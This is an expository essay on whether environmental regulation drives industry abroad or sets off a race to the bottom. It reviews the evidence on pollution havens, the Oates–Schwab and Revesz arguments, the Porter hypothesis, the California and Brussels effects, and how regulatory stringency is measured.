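Jaffe and colleagues drew on more than a hundred studies related to regulation and competitiveness. The estimated effects on exports, trade flows and plant location were mostly small, statistically insignificant or sensitive to the method. James Tobey compared 23 countries' net exports in five dirty industries in 1977 and found that stricter environmental rules had no significant effect in any of them. Bartik found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the strictness of a state's rules changed the rate of small business start-ups by 0.01 standard deviations. Joseph Kalt's results for American trade from 1967 to 1977 depended on the sample. Higher compliance costs had no clear effect on net exports across all industries, but they reduced net exports in manufacturing. That effect grew when he left out chemicals, an industry with high compliance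 costs that exported well.

By 2017, when Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato published their review, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, researchers with better data had found small effects where many earlier studies had found none. Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded that countries that tighten environmental rules before others can lose trade, jobs, plants and productivity in the short run. The losses fall mainly on a limited set of polluting and energy-hungry industries, and are small compared with general trends in production.

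### What small averages can hide

The 0.62 percent cost is an average across clean industries such as printing and dirty ones such as refining, while the haven argument concerns only the few industries that are both dirty and mobile. Levinson found in 1992 that large differences in state rules did not affect where most new plants were built, but had some effect on new branch plants of large companies in polluting industries. Ederington, Levinson and Minier found stronger effects in trade with developing countries than in trade among rich countries, which accounts for most trade.

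Industries that can't easily move can still lose business. Saleem and Gozgor contrast cement and steel, which are slow and expensive to relocate, with certain chemicals whose makers can shift some production more easily. In cement and steel, strict rules may lead firms to cut output, delay investment or import half-finished goods, which would shift production abroad even though no factory had moved.

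Levinson and Taylor, in *Unmasking the pollution haven effect* (2008), accept that a small cost should have a small effect. But small costs can't explain why many studies found no effect, or even found that stricter rules were associated with more exports. They suspect the tests were flawed, in part because unmeasured differences between industries can hide a real effect.

The cost figures are also open to question because they come from firms that stayed in business. If a firm shuts a plant instead of buying a scrubber, the usual estimates record a compliance cost of zero. Costs may also be low because governments keep them low. In the mill example, new mills leave only when the rule costs more than $25 a ton. A government that feared losing them could hold the cost at $24. A researcher would then find a modest cost and no relocation, even though the government had set the rule because it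 feared relocation.

The American record only partly fits this explanation. Total spending on pollution control, including spending by government and households, rose from 0.9 percent of national output in 1972 to 2.1 percent in 1990, so its share more than doubled despite any fear of foreign competition. Fear of competition between states may have mattered more. The House committee report on the 1970 Clean Air Act amendments gave competition between states for new plants as one reason for national emission standards, which no state could then undercut.

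The argument from small costs is also weaker for carbon dioxide, because removing it from a plant's exhaust is expensive. If a mill released two tons of carbon dioxide for each ton of steel, a carbon price of $50 a ton would add $100 to the cost of a ton of steel, or 20 percent of the mill's other costs. An existing mill would stay, because running it would cost $510 per ton of steel, including the carbon price, while rebuilding abroad and shipping the steel home would cost $525. But a firm choosing where to build its next mill would build abroad, because steel from a new mill at home would cost $600 a ton.

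## The case that competition among jurisdictions sets standards well

In the two-state game that ends with both states dropping the scrubber rule, each ton of steel brings residents $50 they would otherwise go without. *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) instead describes a setting in which the last dollar of investment brings residents no extra benefit. Competition for industry then leads each jurisdiction to the standard that suits its own residents, without making anyone else worse off.

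### Wages against dirty air

The model has many small towns. Residents of a town have the same tastes and skills, work where they live, and always have a job. Investors put their money in whichever town pays the most after tax. No town is big enough to change $r$, the return investors can get elsewhere, and pollution stays in the town that emits it. Residents vote on a tax on capital and a limit on pollution.

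Suppose a town loosens its limit a little.

1. Its plants can produce more with the same equipment, so investment there pays more than $r$.
2. Investors bring in capital until the return falls back to $r$.
3. Workers with more equipment produce more, and their wages rise.
4. Investors still earn $r$, so the whole gain goes to residents, who also breathe the dirtier air.

Let $f(k,e)$ be output per worker when each worker has $k$ of capital and the town allows $e$ of pollution per worker. After investors take their return, residents keep $f(k,e) - rk$. One more unit of pollution adds

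$$f_e + t\,\Delta k$$

to that income. Here $f_e$ is the extra output that the unit makes possible with the same capital, $\Delta k$ is the capital it attracts, and $t$ is the tax on each dollar of capital, beyond what the town spends on roads, police and other services for it. The second term arises because investors stop when the last dollar of capital produces $r + t$. They take $r$, and the town keeps $t$.

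Residents do best with $t$ at zero. A positive tax drives away capital and costs them more in wages than it raises, while a subsidy costs them more than it adds to wages. With $t$ at zero, they loosen the limit until

$$MRS = f_e$$

where $MRS$, the marginal rate of substitution, is the income a resident would give up to have one unit less pollution.

For example, suppose a town faces these figures, in dollars a year per resident:

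| Unit of soot allowed | Extra wages | Harm to the resident |
|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 200 |
| Second | 700 | 300 |
| Third | 500 | 400 |
| Fourth | 300 | 500 |

The town allows three units, because the fourth would cost residents $200 more than it paid them. Suppose a second town has the same wages, but its residents mind soot 50 percent more. They put the harm of the third unit at $600, so they allow only two.

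Capital that moves to one town has to leave somewhere else. With no net tax on capital, the last dollar invested in any town produces $r$, all of which goes to its owner, so the residents it leaves behind lose nothing. The towns in the model therefore don't face a prisoner's dilemma, and a national planner would choose the same limits. This holds only for small movements of capital. If a town's only mill closes, or laid-off workers stay unemployed, something like the $50 reappears.

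In the model, a uniform national limit of two units would also cost the first town $100 per resident, and a limit of three would cost the second town the same. *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates 2001) reports a real case from a study of drinking water by Terry Dinan, Maureen Cropper and Paul Portney. American law sets one limit on certain radioactive contaminants, but removing them costs far more per household in a small water system than in a large one. Households on the smallest systems lost $650 or more a year from the rule, and only the very largest systems gained. Drinking water fits the model unusually well because its costs and benefits fall almost entirely on local people.

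### The right to locate as a good for sale

Revesz built a legal argument on this result in 1992 and restated it in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997). He argues that a state that admits a factory is selling the right to locate there, which the factory pays for in taxes and compliance costs. Most people think competition among sellers of ordinary goods is healthy, so Revesz asks people who believe in a race to the bottom to explain why this market is different.

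In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, Revesz considers some ways competition among states might differ from competition among companies. A company that keeps selling below cost goes bankrupt, whereas a state that ruins its residents' health carries on. Revesz accepts this but replies that a state with no rivals could neglect health too, so competition isn't the cause. Another difference is that some of a factory's owners live out of state. If the factory couldn't move, the state could set overly strict rules and make those owners pay for its clean air, but competition prevents this.

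Competition may therefore weaken rules and still improve matters. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, points out that the phrase "race to the bottom" combines two questions, whether rules get weaker and whether that is bad. He reads Revesz as arguing that rules do get weaker but that this is not bad.

Revesz also argues that a federal floor might not help even if states did race. Suppose State 1's air rules cost a mill $2 a ton and its worker safety rules cost $8, while State 2's air rules cost $8 and its safety rules cost $2. Mills pay $10 in either state and have no reason to move. Congress then requires air rules that cost $8 everywhere. State 1's mills now pay $16 while State 2's still pay $10, and State 1 may cut its safety rules to $2 to keep its mills. If Congress sets a floor on safety as well, states can compete through consumer law, liability law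 or taxes. Revesz concludes that only ending state autonomy altogether would stop a race.

Daniel Esty replied that it would still help to shift competition from environmental policy, where costs and benefits are obscure and some damage is permanent, to areas where officials can compare them more easily. Revesz answered that uncertainty can make the losses from a race smaller as well as larger. Esty's point seems stronger when the competition shifts to taxes, because a governor who cuts them will see the lost revenue in the next budget, while illness from soot may take decades to appear.

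### Relaxing the assumptions

Towns may tax capital because they have no other good way to pay for schools and parks. Suppose each unit of soot in the table attracts $5,000 of capital per resident, and the net tax is 5 percent, so each unit also brings in $250 of revenue. If the wage figures stay the same, the fourth unit is worth $550 to residents and does $500 of harm, so they allow it. The limit is then too lax for the country as a whole, because the revenue comes at the expense of the town that lost the capital.

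A subsidy has the opposite effect. If the town pays investors 5 percent to come, the third unit is worth only $250 and residents stop at two. Revesz says the evidence is mixed on whether states, on balance, tax or subsidise capital, so this argument alone can't establish the direction of the error.

**Bargaining power.** A single large firm that can choose among many towns can extract a rule that is too lax, while a state with the only deep harbour on a coast can insist on one that is too strict. James Markusen, Edward Morey and Nancy Olewiler found that competition could produce either error, depending on fixed and transport costs, in industries that build only a few plants because larger plants have much lower unit costs.

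Hikaru Ogawa and David Wildasin found in 2009 that governments competing through capital taxes alone reach the efficient outcome even when pollution crosses borders. In their model, the total stock of capital is fixed, and each unit pollutes equally wherever it goes. If half of a factory's smoke blows over the border, driving the factory into the neighbouring jurisdiction cleans the home air by half its smoke and dirties the neighbour's by the same amount. When each government sets its tax on that basis, capital ends up where a planner would put it.

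Yamagishi (2018), in *Transboundary Pollution, Tax Competition, and the Efficiency of Uncoordinated Environmental Regulation*, models governments that also choose how clean each factory must be. A scrubber cleans the neighbour's air too, but the home government ignores that benefit, so it sets rules that are too loose. The rules can still be too strict if the voter who decides policy owns more capital than average.

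National law doesn't automatically stop smoke from drifting across state lines. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited pollution in the air of each area, and a state could comply by letting its plants build taller chimneys that sent the smoke elsewhere. According to Revesz, the United States had two chimneys higher than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

**Free permission to pollute.** The result also depends on residents getting the value of the pollution they permit. Suppose the town instead gives plants a free allowance in proportion to their capital. Oates shows that efficiency then requires a charge on each dollar of capital of

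$$\frac{e}{k}\,f_e,$$

which is the value of the pollution allowance that comes with it. A town that can levy this charge will choose to. If it can't, the free allowance acts as a subsidy to investors who could go anywhere. Residents get less than $f_e$ from each extra unit of pollution and hold the limit too tight. This fits earlier work by Wellisch and Glazer, which, in Yamagishi's summary, found that local rules for mobile firms can be too severe under some types of regulation.

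Competition can produce poor standards when officials don't represent the people harmed by pollution. Oates and Schwab found that environmental choices go wrong when a town's residents are not all alike. For instance, a majority living on wages may ignore the polluted air that pensioners breathe. Swire thinks the deeper problem is that officials don't follow their residents' wishes. A firm knows roughly what a scrubber will cost and pays for it at once, while the people it would protect get a slightly lower chance of illness years later, and most never learn that they benefited. The firm therefore lobbies harder. It also bargains better, because it can calculate when an offer is worth taking, while a state has only a rough idea of what clean air is worth. The state may drive the firm away by asking too much, or get less than the firm would have accepted by asking too little.

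People not yet born cannot vote, but Oates argues that house prices partly protect their interests. If buyers expect a town's air or water to get worse, they pay less for its houses, so today's owners bear some of the cost of future damage. This works only for damage that buyers know about.

### Keeping out plants that somebody needs

Local politics can also produce rules that are too strict. Suppose a region needs a waste dump that would save its residents $10 million a year. The host town would lose $3 million from smells and lower property values and gain $1 million in jobs and fees. Every town therefore refuses, and the region goes without a dump that would have left it $8 million better off.

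Swire calls this the race to the bottom in reverse. The usual lobbying pattern is reversed because the people harmed live close together and know who they are, while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone else. He uses "race to undesirability" for both failures, since a rule can be bad for society by being too strict or too lax. A little over $2 million from the rest of the region would be enough to change the host town's decision, if the other towns could agree on how to share the payment.

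When a factory's jobs and pollution are equally visible, Swire expects developers and neighbours to fight back and forth, with the outcome depending on who has more political power. Neighbours who object to everything may then offset an industry that would otherwise get its way.

### Revesz's reply to his critics

Revesz's main reply was that his critics had shown that competition could go wrong, but not that it makes rules too lax. Esty, for example, suggested that states bidding for a factory tend to overpay. If they overpay with tax breaks, the Oates and Schwab model predicts that pollution rules will be too strict, and the remedy would be a federal ceiling on how strict they can be. Engel conceded that the direction of the error is hard to predict but thought this mattered little for policy. Revesz disagreed, because a minimum standard makes things worse if rules are already too strict.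 He added that Engel had found that some states relax standards to attract industry, but had not established whether those standards were sensible or excessive to begin with.

Revesz was less convincing on Esty's claim that a state can gain by undercutting its rivals. He said this could be true only if the states had been colluding to keep standards too high, but that assumes the competitive market Esty was disputing. In the two-state game, each state gains by undercutting a rule that is right for both, because each new mill is worth a lot to residents.

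He noted that Swire had not tried to show that Congress resists industry lobbying better than state legislatures do. National environmental groups have more people to organise and more regional priorities to reconcile, whereas many large firms already operate nationwide. Swire suspected that national media coverage of disasters helps offset this disadvantage, and cited the burning of Ohio's Cuyahoga River before Congress passed the Clean Water Act.

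### Too little, too much or about right

| Theory predicts | When |
|---|---|
| About the right amount of protection | Towns are small and numerous, capital pays only for the services it uses, pollution stays local, displaced workers find other jobs, and officials follow residents' wishes |
| Too little | Governments tax capital on balance, a large firm can play towns against one another, smoke crosses borders, or the people harmed are scattered and poorly informed |
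| Too much | Governments subsidise capital or hand mobile firms free allowances, a state controls a site that firms can't do without, or one town bears the harm of a plant that benefits many others |
| Either error | An industry builds only a few large plants, or a town's residents have conflicting interests |

Several of these conditions can hold at once, and their effects may partly cancel out. Oates argues that the size of the error matters more than its direction, and that economists have hardly measured it. The closest estimate he found, by Ian Parry, is for tax competition. In Parry's model, regional governments can tax only mobile capital, and the resulting losses are typically less than 3 percent of the revenue they raise. Oates takes this as a hint that the losses from competition over pollution rules may also be modest. But the estimate is for governments that try to do their best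 for residents, so it doesn't measure the losses when officials favour industry, as Swire expects.

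## The case that strict rules pay for themselves or spread to other places

Nearly all the arguments so far rest on the assumption that strict rules cost firms something. Michael Porter, a Harvard Business School professor, challenged that assumption in a 1991 *Scientific American* essay. Porter and van der Linde (1995) developed his argument in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*. They argue that well-designed strict rules push firms to innovate, and that the innovation can repay some or all of the cost of complying. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. If the savings exceed the cost, firms in a strict state make goods more cheaply than firms in a lax one, and the state has no reason to weaken its rules.

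Strict rules may also spread to other places even if they aren't profitable. If a large market requires a cleaner product, foreign firms that sell there may find it easier to make the cleaner product for everyone, and the standard then reaches places whose governments never adopted it.

### Pollution as wasted material

Porter and van der Linde argue that pollution is often something the firm has paid for and failed to use. One of their examples is the Robbins Company, a Massachusetts jewellery maker that faced closure for breaking the limits on its wastewater. Instead of building a treatment plant for about $500,000, Robbins spent $220,000 on a system that purified and reused its plating water. The system improved the plating and saved more than $115,000 a year, so it paid for itself in about two years.

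How much such changes save depends on what they are compared with. A 3M plant that coated tablets spent $60,000 to replace a solvent with water. This saved $15,000 a year in solvent and $180,000 in pollution control equipment, but the plant would have needed that equipment only because of the rules. Without the rules, the change would have taken four years to pay for itself, and a firm with better uses for its money might have turned it down. Savings also do not always keep a plant open. New standards made Ciba-Geigy re-examine the wastewater at a New Jersey dye plant. The resulting changes raised the plant's yield by 40 percent and saved $740,000 a year, but the plant later closed.

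Porter and van der Linde also think a strict rule can cost less than a mild one. A mill that faces a mild limit adds a scrubber, which only cuts pollution. A strict limit may make it redesign the furnace, which costs more but may save fuel and ore. If the savings grow faster than the cost as the rule tightens, the net cost falls.

In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, Jaffe and Palmer (1997) split the Porter hypothesis into three versions that researchers could test separately. The *weak* form is only that well-designed rules prompt innovation. The *strong* form is that in many cases the gains from that innovation exceed the cost of the rule. The *narrow* form is that flexible rules, such as emission charges, prompt more innovation than rules that prescribe particular equipment.

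Suppose the scrubber rule, which costs $7.50 a ton of steel, leads a mill's engineers to a furnace change that saves $3 a ton, reducing the net cost to $4.50. This fits the weak form of the Porter hypothesis, which holds only that regulation prompts innovation. The strong form holds that the savings exceed the cost of the rule, so the change would have to save more than $7.50 a ton. If it saved $9, the mill would make steel for $498.50 a ton and could undersell an unregulated mill across the river that makes it for $500.

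### Why firms would leave the money there

Economists compared the claim to saying that $10 bills lie unclaimed on the pavement. They argued that if the furnace change were worth $9 a ton, the mill would have made it before there was a rule. A rule takes away some of a firm's options, so the best one left can't be better than the best one it had before.

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) made this objection in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, published in the same journal issue. This is the same Wallace Oates who wrote about competing towns. They accepted that savings sometimes occur but called them special cases, tiny compared with the cost of pollution control. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, which summarizes the exchange, gives their 1992 figures for the United States, where pollution control cost $102 billion and saved less than $2 billion, or under 2% of the spending.

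Porter and van der Linde replied that such figures leave out savings that firms find hard to identify, and that industry tends to overestimate costs before a rule takes effect. In one study of pulp and paper, firms forecast a cost of $16.40 a ton and paid $4.00 to $5.50. During the debate on the 1970 Clean Air Act, Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the law would halt American car production after January 1, 1975. These are good reasons to distrust industry forecasts. But the paper makers still paid something, so their example supports only the claim that innovation lowers costs, not that it eliminates them.

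Their broadest evidence is a survey of 29 chemical plants by INFORM, an environmental research group. Of 181 projects to cut waste at the source, only one raised net costs. Nearly two-thirds of the 38 projects with payback data recovered their cost within six months. But the survey covered projects the plants had chosen to carry out, and it did not compare them with the same plants' spending on ordinary pollution controls. The economist Richard Morgenstern compared relying on this kind of evidence to looking only at the winners of a race.

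The objection still assumes that firms find and take every profitable opportunity. In *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2013) review several reasons they might not.

Managers may not know that a saving exists. Scientists at Raytheon, an electronics and defence company, first thought they could not stop using ozone-depleting chemicals to clean circuit boards. When the law forced them to stop, they found a substitute that was cheaper to use and raised average product quality.

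Managers may also know about a saving and put it off. Suppose a project costs $100,000 today and returns $150,000 a year later, and the manager values every future dollar at 60 cents. Doing the project now looks like a loss, because the manager values the return at only $90,000. If the project waits a year, the cost is also in the future, so the manager compares $60,000 with $90,000 and sees a gain. The manager therefore plans to do it next year but makes the same plan a year later, so a rule that forces the investment makes the firm richer.

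A rule that makes managers invest in savings they overlooked also forces the investment on managers who were right to refuse it. To avoid this, a regulator would have to know which managers were right. Some of the evidence for overlooked savings doesn't involve strict rules. Under Green Lights, a voluntary American programme, firms got free advice on efficient lighting, and nearly 80 percent of the lighting projects they reported paid for themselves within two years.

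A firm may put off adopting a new process because competitors will copy what it learns. Suppose the process is worth $3 million to each of ten mills. A mill that tries it alone spends $5 million on trial and error, but if all ten start together and learn from one another, each spends $2 million. Each mill would rather wait for another to start, since going first would mean losing $2 million. A rule that makes all ten start leaves each of them $1 million better off. Mohr's 2002 model works along these lines, without assuming that anyone makes a mistake.

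Knowledge that spreads to neighbouring mills also spreads abroad, though. David Popp found that patents on controls for sulphur and nitrogen oxides cited earlier patents from other countries. A foreign mill that no rule forces to act early can copy the process and get the saving without paying for the trials. The strict country's mills may be better off than before but have no advantage over their foreign competitors.

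Firms that meet a strict standard first gain a lead if other countries later adopt it, because they already have the products. Porter and van der Linde cite Cummins Engine, which developed cleaner truck engines to meet American rules and then gained market share abroad. Scandinavian paper makers adopted cleaner processes early, and Scandinavian makers of bleaching equipment then sold it around the world.

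In the Scandinavian case, the export gains went to the equipment makers, while the paper mills paid for the equipment. Such gains also depend on other countries adopting similar rules. Porter and van der Linde say that American expertise in cleaning up abandoned waste sites is of little use to exporters if no other country requires a comparable clean-up.

### Research, patents and profits

Tests have generally supported the weak form. Jaffe and Palmer followed American manufacturing industries over time and found that when an industry's compliance spending rose by 10 percent, its later research spending rose by about 1.5 percent. They found little evidence that patents also increased, but they counted patents of every kind. Ambec and colleagues list eight studies of environmental patents alone, all of which found a positive link with regulation.

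Some of the extra research could displace other research. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, tested this with the European Union's carbon market, which covers only plants that meet certain criteria. They used those criteria to separate the scheme's effect from other influences on patenting. The scheme raised low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 percent among regulated firms and did not reduce their other patenting. Patenting by firms outside the scheme did not change. Low-carbon patenting across Europe therefore rose by only about 1 percent, which implies that regulated firms accounted for only about a tenth of all low-carbon patenting.

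A patented scrubber that improves on the old one makes steel cheaper to produce than before, but still not cheaper than it would be with no scrubber. Supporting the strong form of the Porter hypothesis, that strict rules pay for themselves, therefore requires evidence on firms' overall performance.

Paul Lanoie and colleagues used a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries to study how rules affect innovation and how that innovation affects business performance. Companies that reported stricter rules innovated more, and the innovation improved their performance. But the rules also hurt performance directly, and on average the innovation offset only part of that cost, as Porter and van der Linde had said would sometimes happen.

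In an earlier study of 17 Quebec manufacturing sectors, Lanoie and two co-authors found that stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year, raised it slightly in the second, and raised it more in the third and fourth. The later gains more than made up for the first year's loss. Most studies compare rules and productivity in the same year, so they would record only the loss.

Mark Cohen, who co-wrote *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, later published a 2018 meta-analysis with Adeline Tubb, a statistical summary of more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect in either direction. Positive effects were more likely in studies of whole states or countries than in studies of plants, firms or industries. That could be because the gains go to firms other than the regulated ones, such as equipment makers. It could also be because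 countries with strict rules tend to have good courts and banks, which also makes Shapiro's comparison of exports hard to interpret.

### What happened inside 1.2 million plant records

The largest single test of the strong form was *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. It used nearly 1.2 million annual observations of individual American factories from 1972 to 1993. Counties enter and leave nonattainment from year to year, separately for each of several pollutants, so Greenstone and colleagues could compare polluting plants in years when their counties were in nonattainment with the same plants in other years. They used non-polluting plants in the same counties to account for local booms and slumps.

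They measured total factor productivity, which is how much a plant produces from a given amount of labour, capital, materials and energy. This avoids Porter and van der Linde's complaint that cost surveys ignore savings. If a rule had led a plant to waste less material, the saving would have appeared as higher productivity.

The result was the 2.6 percent loss among surviving polluters. Greenstone and colleagues thought the true loss was larger, for two reasons whose effects they could estimate.

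- Most census records give a plant's revenue and not its physical output, so a plant that raises its prices looks more productive than it is. For ready-mixed concrete, the records also give cubic yards. There, nonattainment raised prices by 2.7 percent and cut physical productivity by an estimated 3.3 percent, although the second figure is imprecise. Revenue alone showed a drop of only 0.6 percent. Across manufacturing, prices rose by about 0.35 percent for each 1 percent fall in productivity, so a measured loss of 2.6 percent implies a true loss of 2.6/0.65, or 4.0 percent.
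- The plants that suffered most were probably the ones that closed, and closed plants drop out of the data. About 3.7 percent of plants closed in an average year, and nonattainment added 0.4 percentage points for polluters.

With both corrections, the loss was 4.8 percent, or about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, equal to 8.8 percent of manufacturing profits. The corrections rest on assumptions, chiefly that prices respond to the cost of regulation as they do to other changes in productivity. The uncorrected estimate of 2.6 percent is firmer, though it fell to 1.6 percent when Greenstone and colleagues left out plants that had changed industry, and rose to 4.4 percent when they used more detailed controls.

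The effect on productivity varied widely by industry. Makers of organic chemicals lost about 17 percent, or $9.2 billion a year, which is most of the $11 billion uncorrected estimate for all polluting plants. Pulp and paper mills gained 2.5 percent. Rules on carbon monoxide appeared to raise productivity, which fits the Porter hypothesis, but the gain disappeared when Greenstone and colleagues dropped oil refineries from the group of heavy polluters. Refineries also lost productivity under the sulphur dioxide rules, which roughly cancelled out their gain under the carbon monoxide rules. An earlier study had found that refineries around Los Angeles were more productive than other American refineries despite stricter air rules, so the hypothesis may sometimes hold in refining.

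Productivity did not recover over time as it had in Quebec. Greenstone and colleagues found that a year in nonattainment lowered productivity by 3.1 percent in total over that year and the next two, compared with 1.7 percent in the first year alone for the same group of plants. This doesn't rule out slower gains. If a plant in a strict county invented something that factories everywhere then copied, productivity would rise in strict and lax counties alike, and a comparison between them would miss it.

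### Whether better rules would do better

Porter and van der Linde's more general answer to results like these is that American environmental law was badly designed. They wanted rules that set goals but let firms choose the method, encourage continuous improvement, and minimize uncertainty. The Clean Air Act rules of this period generally required plants to install specific equipment, so on this view Greenstone and colleagues measured the cost of rigid rules and did not test the narrow form of the Porter hypothesis.

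The best evidence for flexibility comes from American power plants. In 1990 Congress replaced rules on sulphur dioxide equipment with a limited number of emission permits that firms could trade. Analysts had expected permits to cost $300 to $600 a ton or more in the first phase, but early prices were $170 to $250. Firms blended different coals and improved their scrubbers. Responsibility for compliance moved from engineers and chemists to financial executives, who treated the permits as assets. Dallas Burtraw found that the change encouraged innovation and greatly reduced costs, but that the programme still cost firms money overall. Sweden came closer to cutting pollution for free with a charge on nitrogen oxides, introduced in 1992. A study of 114 combustion plants found large cuts at little or no cost over the next few years.

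Mulatu (2018), in *Environmental Regulation and International Competitiveness*, argues that most tests of the Porter hypothesis use the wrong industries. Porter's theory of competitiveness is about knowledge-intensive industries, so evidence from steel or cement is a weak test of it. A fair test would examine well-designed rules in high-value industries. Mulatu concludes that the hypothesis remains "largely unscathed".

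That protects the hypothesis but makes it less relevant to pollution havens, where the worry is about steel, cement and chemicals. The hypothesis also becomes very hard to refute if any rule that proves costly counts as badly designed. For dirty industries, the evidence supports only the claim that innovation often recovers part of the cost of a strict rule, and that flexible rules help it do so. The cost that pushes firms toward havens is therefore lower than engineers would predict from equipment prices, but it is seldom zero.

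### One design for every market

Strict rules can also spread without saving anyone money. Federal law long let California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and let other states copy them. The political scientist David Vogel, in *Trading Up* (1995), used the name "California effect" for the way a large, rich jurisdiction with strict standards can lead other places to tighten theirs. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a European version in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*.

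The mechanism starts with a firm that sells in both a strict market and a lax one. Suppose a carmaker has decided to keep selling in the strict market, so it must make the clean design anyway. It can sell the same car everywhere or build a dirtier, cheaper version for the lax market. Let $d$ be the extra cost of the clean design per car, $q$ the number of cars it sells in the lax market, and $F$ the yearly cost of running a second version. If buyers in the lax market won't pay extra for a cleaner car, the firm sells one design everywhere when

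$$d\,q < F.$$

If clean exhaust adds $150 to each car and a second version would cost $80 million a year, a firm that sells 400,000 cars a year in the lax market saves $20 million a year by making them all clean. If it sells 800,000 there, it saves $40 million by making two versions. The size of the strict market affects the firm's earlier decision about whether to meet that market's rules and sell there, but not the choice between one version and two.

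Bradford lists five conditions. The market must be large, its officials must be able to write and enforce detailed rules, and its government must want strict ones. The rules must apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers. The firm must find it impractical or too expensive to make different versions for different places. EU limits on lead and other hazardous substances in electronics meet these conditions, since a phone maker has little reason to run a separate production line with leaded solder for countries that allow it.

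Bradford distinguishes this change in firms' behaviour from the change in foreign law that can follow. A firm that already makes the clean design everywhere pays nothing extra if its home government adopts the strict rule, while local rivals that never exported have to switch to it. The wish to beat competitors, which drives the race to the bottom, then gives the exporter a reason to lobby for the stricter standard.

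### Rules on products and rules on production

Everything in the carmaker's example depends on the rule being about the car. A rule about the factory that makes it works differently.

A product rule applies to whatever is sold in a market, wherever it was made. A carmaker can't escape an exhaust limit in California by moving its plant to Mexico, so the rule gives it no reason to move. A production rule, such as the scrubber rule, applies to plants inside the border. It raises costs for mills in the strict state but leaves the mill across the river free to sell there at $500.

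Firms can also vary their production methods between countries more easily than their product designs. A steel company can run a clean mill in one country and a dirty one in another, and buyers can't tell the steel apart. The company doesn't have to pay for a second design, so $F$ is close to zero. It may still choose to install the same equipment everywhere, but selling in the strict market doesn't require it to.

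Production rules are also harder to enforce than product rules. An inspector can test a car's exhaust or measure the lead in a toy, but can't tell from a piece of steel how much soot its mill released. To apply a production rule to imports, a government needs reliable information from factories in other countries, whose governments may not want to provide it.

Trade law has added another obstacle. In 1991 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods, found against an American ban on Mexican tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins. The tuna itself was no different from other tuna. Later rulings have given governments more room to consider production methods, within limits.

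Technology for meeting production rules spreads more easily than the rules themselves, as sales of Scandinavian bleaching equipment show. A paper mill in a country with lax rules may buy the cleaner machine because it is now the standard model or uses less material, but it has no reason to buy a more expensive one whose only advantage is cleaner air.

The California and Brussels effects are therefore weakest where the fear of pollution havens is strongest, because most of the soot and sulphur in dispute comes from making goods rather than using them. The European Union's carbon charge on imports partly makes up for this weakness. The EU reduces the charge by any carbon price already paid abroad, which gives foreign governments a reason to collect the money themselves.

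## How to tell whether regulation moved an industry

Proponents of the four views disagree about facts as well as theory. They differ on whether dirty output moves from strict places to lax ones within a country, whether it also crosses borders, whether governments weaken their rules in response, and whether people are then worse off than under a common standard. Someone who fears a race to the bottom answers yes to all four questions. Economists who think compliance costs are small may accept some movement between counties but expect little between countries. Oates and Revesz dispute only the last point, so they can accept that industry moves and even that rules loosen. Porter doubts that well-designed strict rules put firms at a disadvantage.

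Researchers can use data on plants and trade to study whether regulation moves output. For years, most of them found that it hardly did, partly because of their methods.

### Why early studies found so little

In 1991 the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger tested whether American industries with high pollution control costs faced more imports from Mexico. They used a cross-section, comparing many industries in a single year, 1987. Costs had only a small and statistically insignificant relation to imports. For goods that Mexican plants had assembled for American firms, higher costs were associated with less Mexican production, the opposite of what the pollution haven effect predicts.

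Cherniwchan and Taylor (2021), in *International Trade and the Environment*, compare this test with an ideal experiment in which a government picks industries at random, imposes a rule on them and leaves the rest alone. If trade later changed more in the regulated industries, the rule would be the likely cause, but real governments don't choose industries at random.

Suppose a region has a deep harbour and cheap electricity. Aluminium smelters open there, the air gets worse, and residents demand and get strict pollution rules. A researcher who doesn't account for the region's advantages sees many smelters under strict rules and may conclude that such rules don't deter smelters, or even attract them.

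Trade can also affect regulation. If an industry that is losing sales to imports persuades the government to regulate it less strictly, imports rise while the industry's compliance costs fall. A comparison across industries would then link high imports to lax domestic rules, even if every tightening of the rules had reduced domestic firms' sales.

Some researchers took such results as support for the Porter hypothesis, though Levinson and Taylor blame the tests.

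### Measuring stringency

Researchers can't directly observe how strict regulation is. Brunel and Levinson (2016), in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, describe four obstacles to measuring it. Rules cover many pollutants and take many forms, so one number can't capture them. Rules and industry influence each other. A place's average compliance cost depends on which industries it has. It also depends on the age of their equipment, since older plants are often exempt.

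Each of the common measures has its own weakness:

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Abatement spending | What firms report spending on pollution control | Plants that close because of a rule report nothing |
| Index of written law | Which policies a country has and how strict they are on paper | Officials may not enforce them |
| Enforcement counts | Inspections, violations and fines | A place may have few fines because firms comply or because nobody checks |
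| Energy prices | What firms pay for fuel and power, including taxes | Prices also depend on local fuel supplies, and have little to do with pollution that doesn't come from burning fuel |

Abatement investment can fall even as rules get tougher. American manufacturers' investment in pollution control equipment fell from about 0.8 percent of value added in 1975 to 0.2 percent in 1984, yet between 1977 and 1986 the share that the average industry spent on running its controls roughly doubled. Levinson and Taylor suggest that investment may have fallen because dirty production moved abroad, firms switched to cleaner processes that are hard to count as pollution control, or owners kept exempt old plants running.

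The mix of industries also distorts comparisons between places. A state with many refineries has high average compliance costs even if its rules are ordinary. Levinson's *An Industry-Adjusted Index of State Environmental Compliance Costs* (1999) corrects for this by comparing each state's actual spending with what its industries would have spent at national average rates. States with higher adjusted costs tended to get lower ratings for effort from environmental organisations. A study of plant location could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it used the adjusted costs or the ratings.

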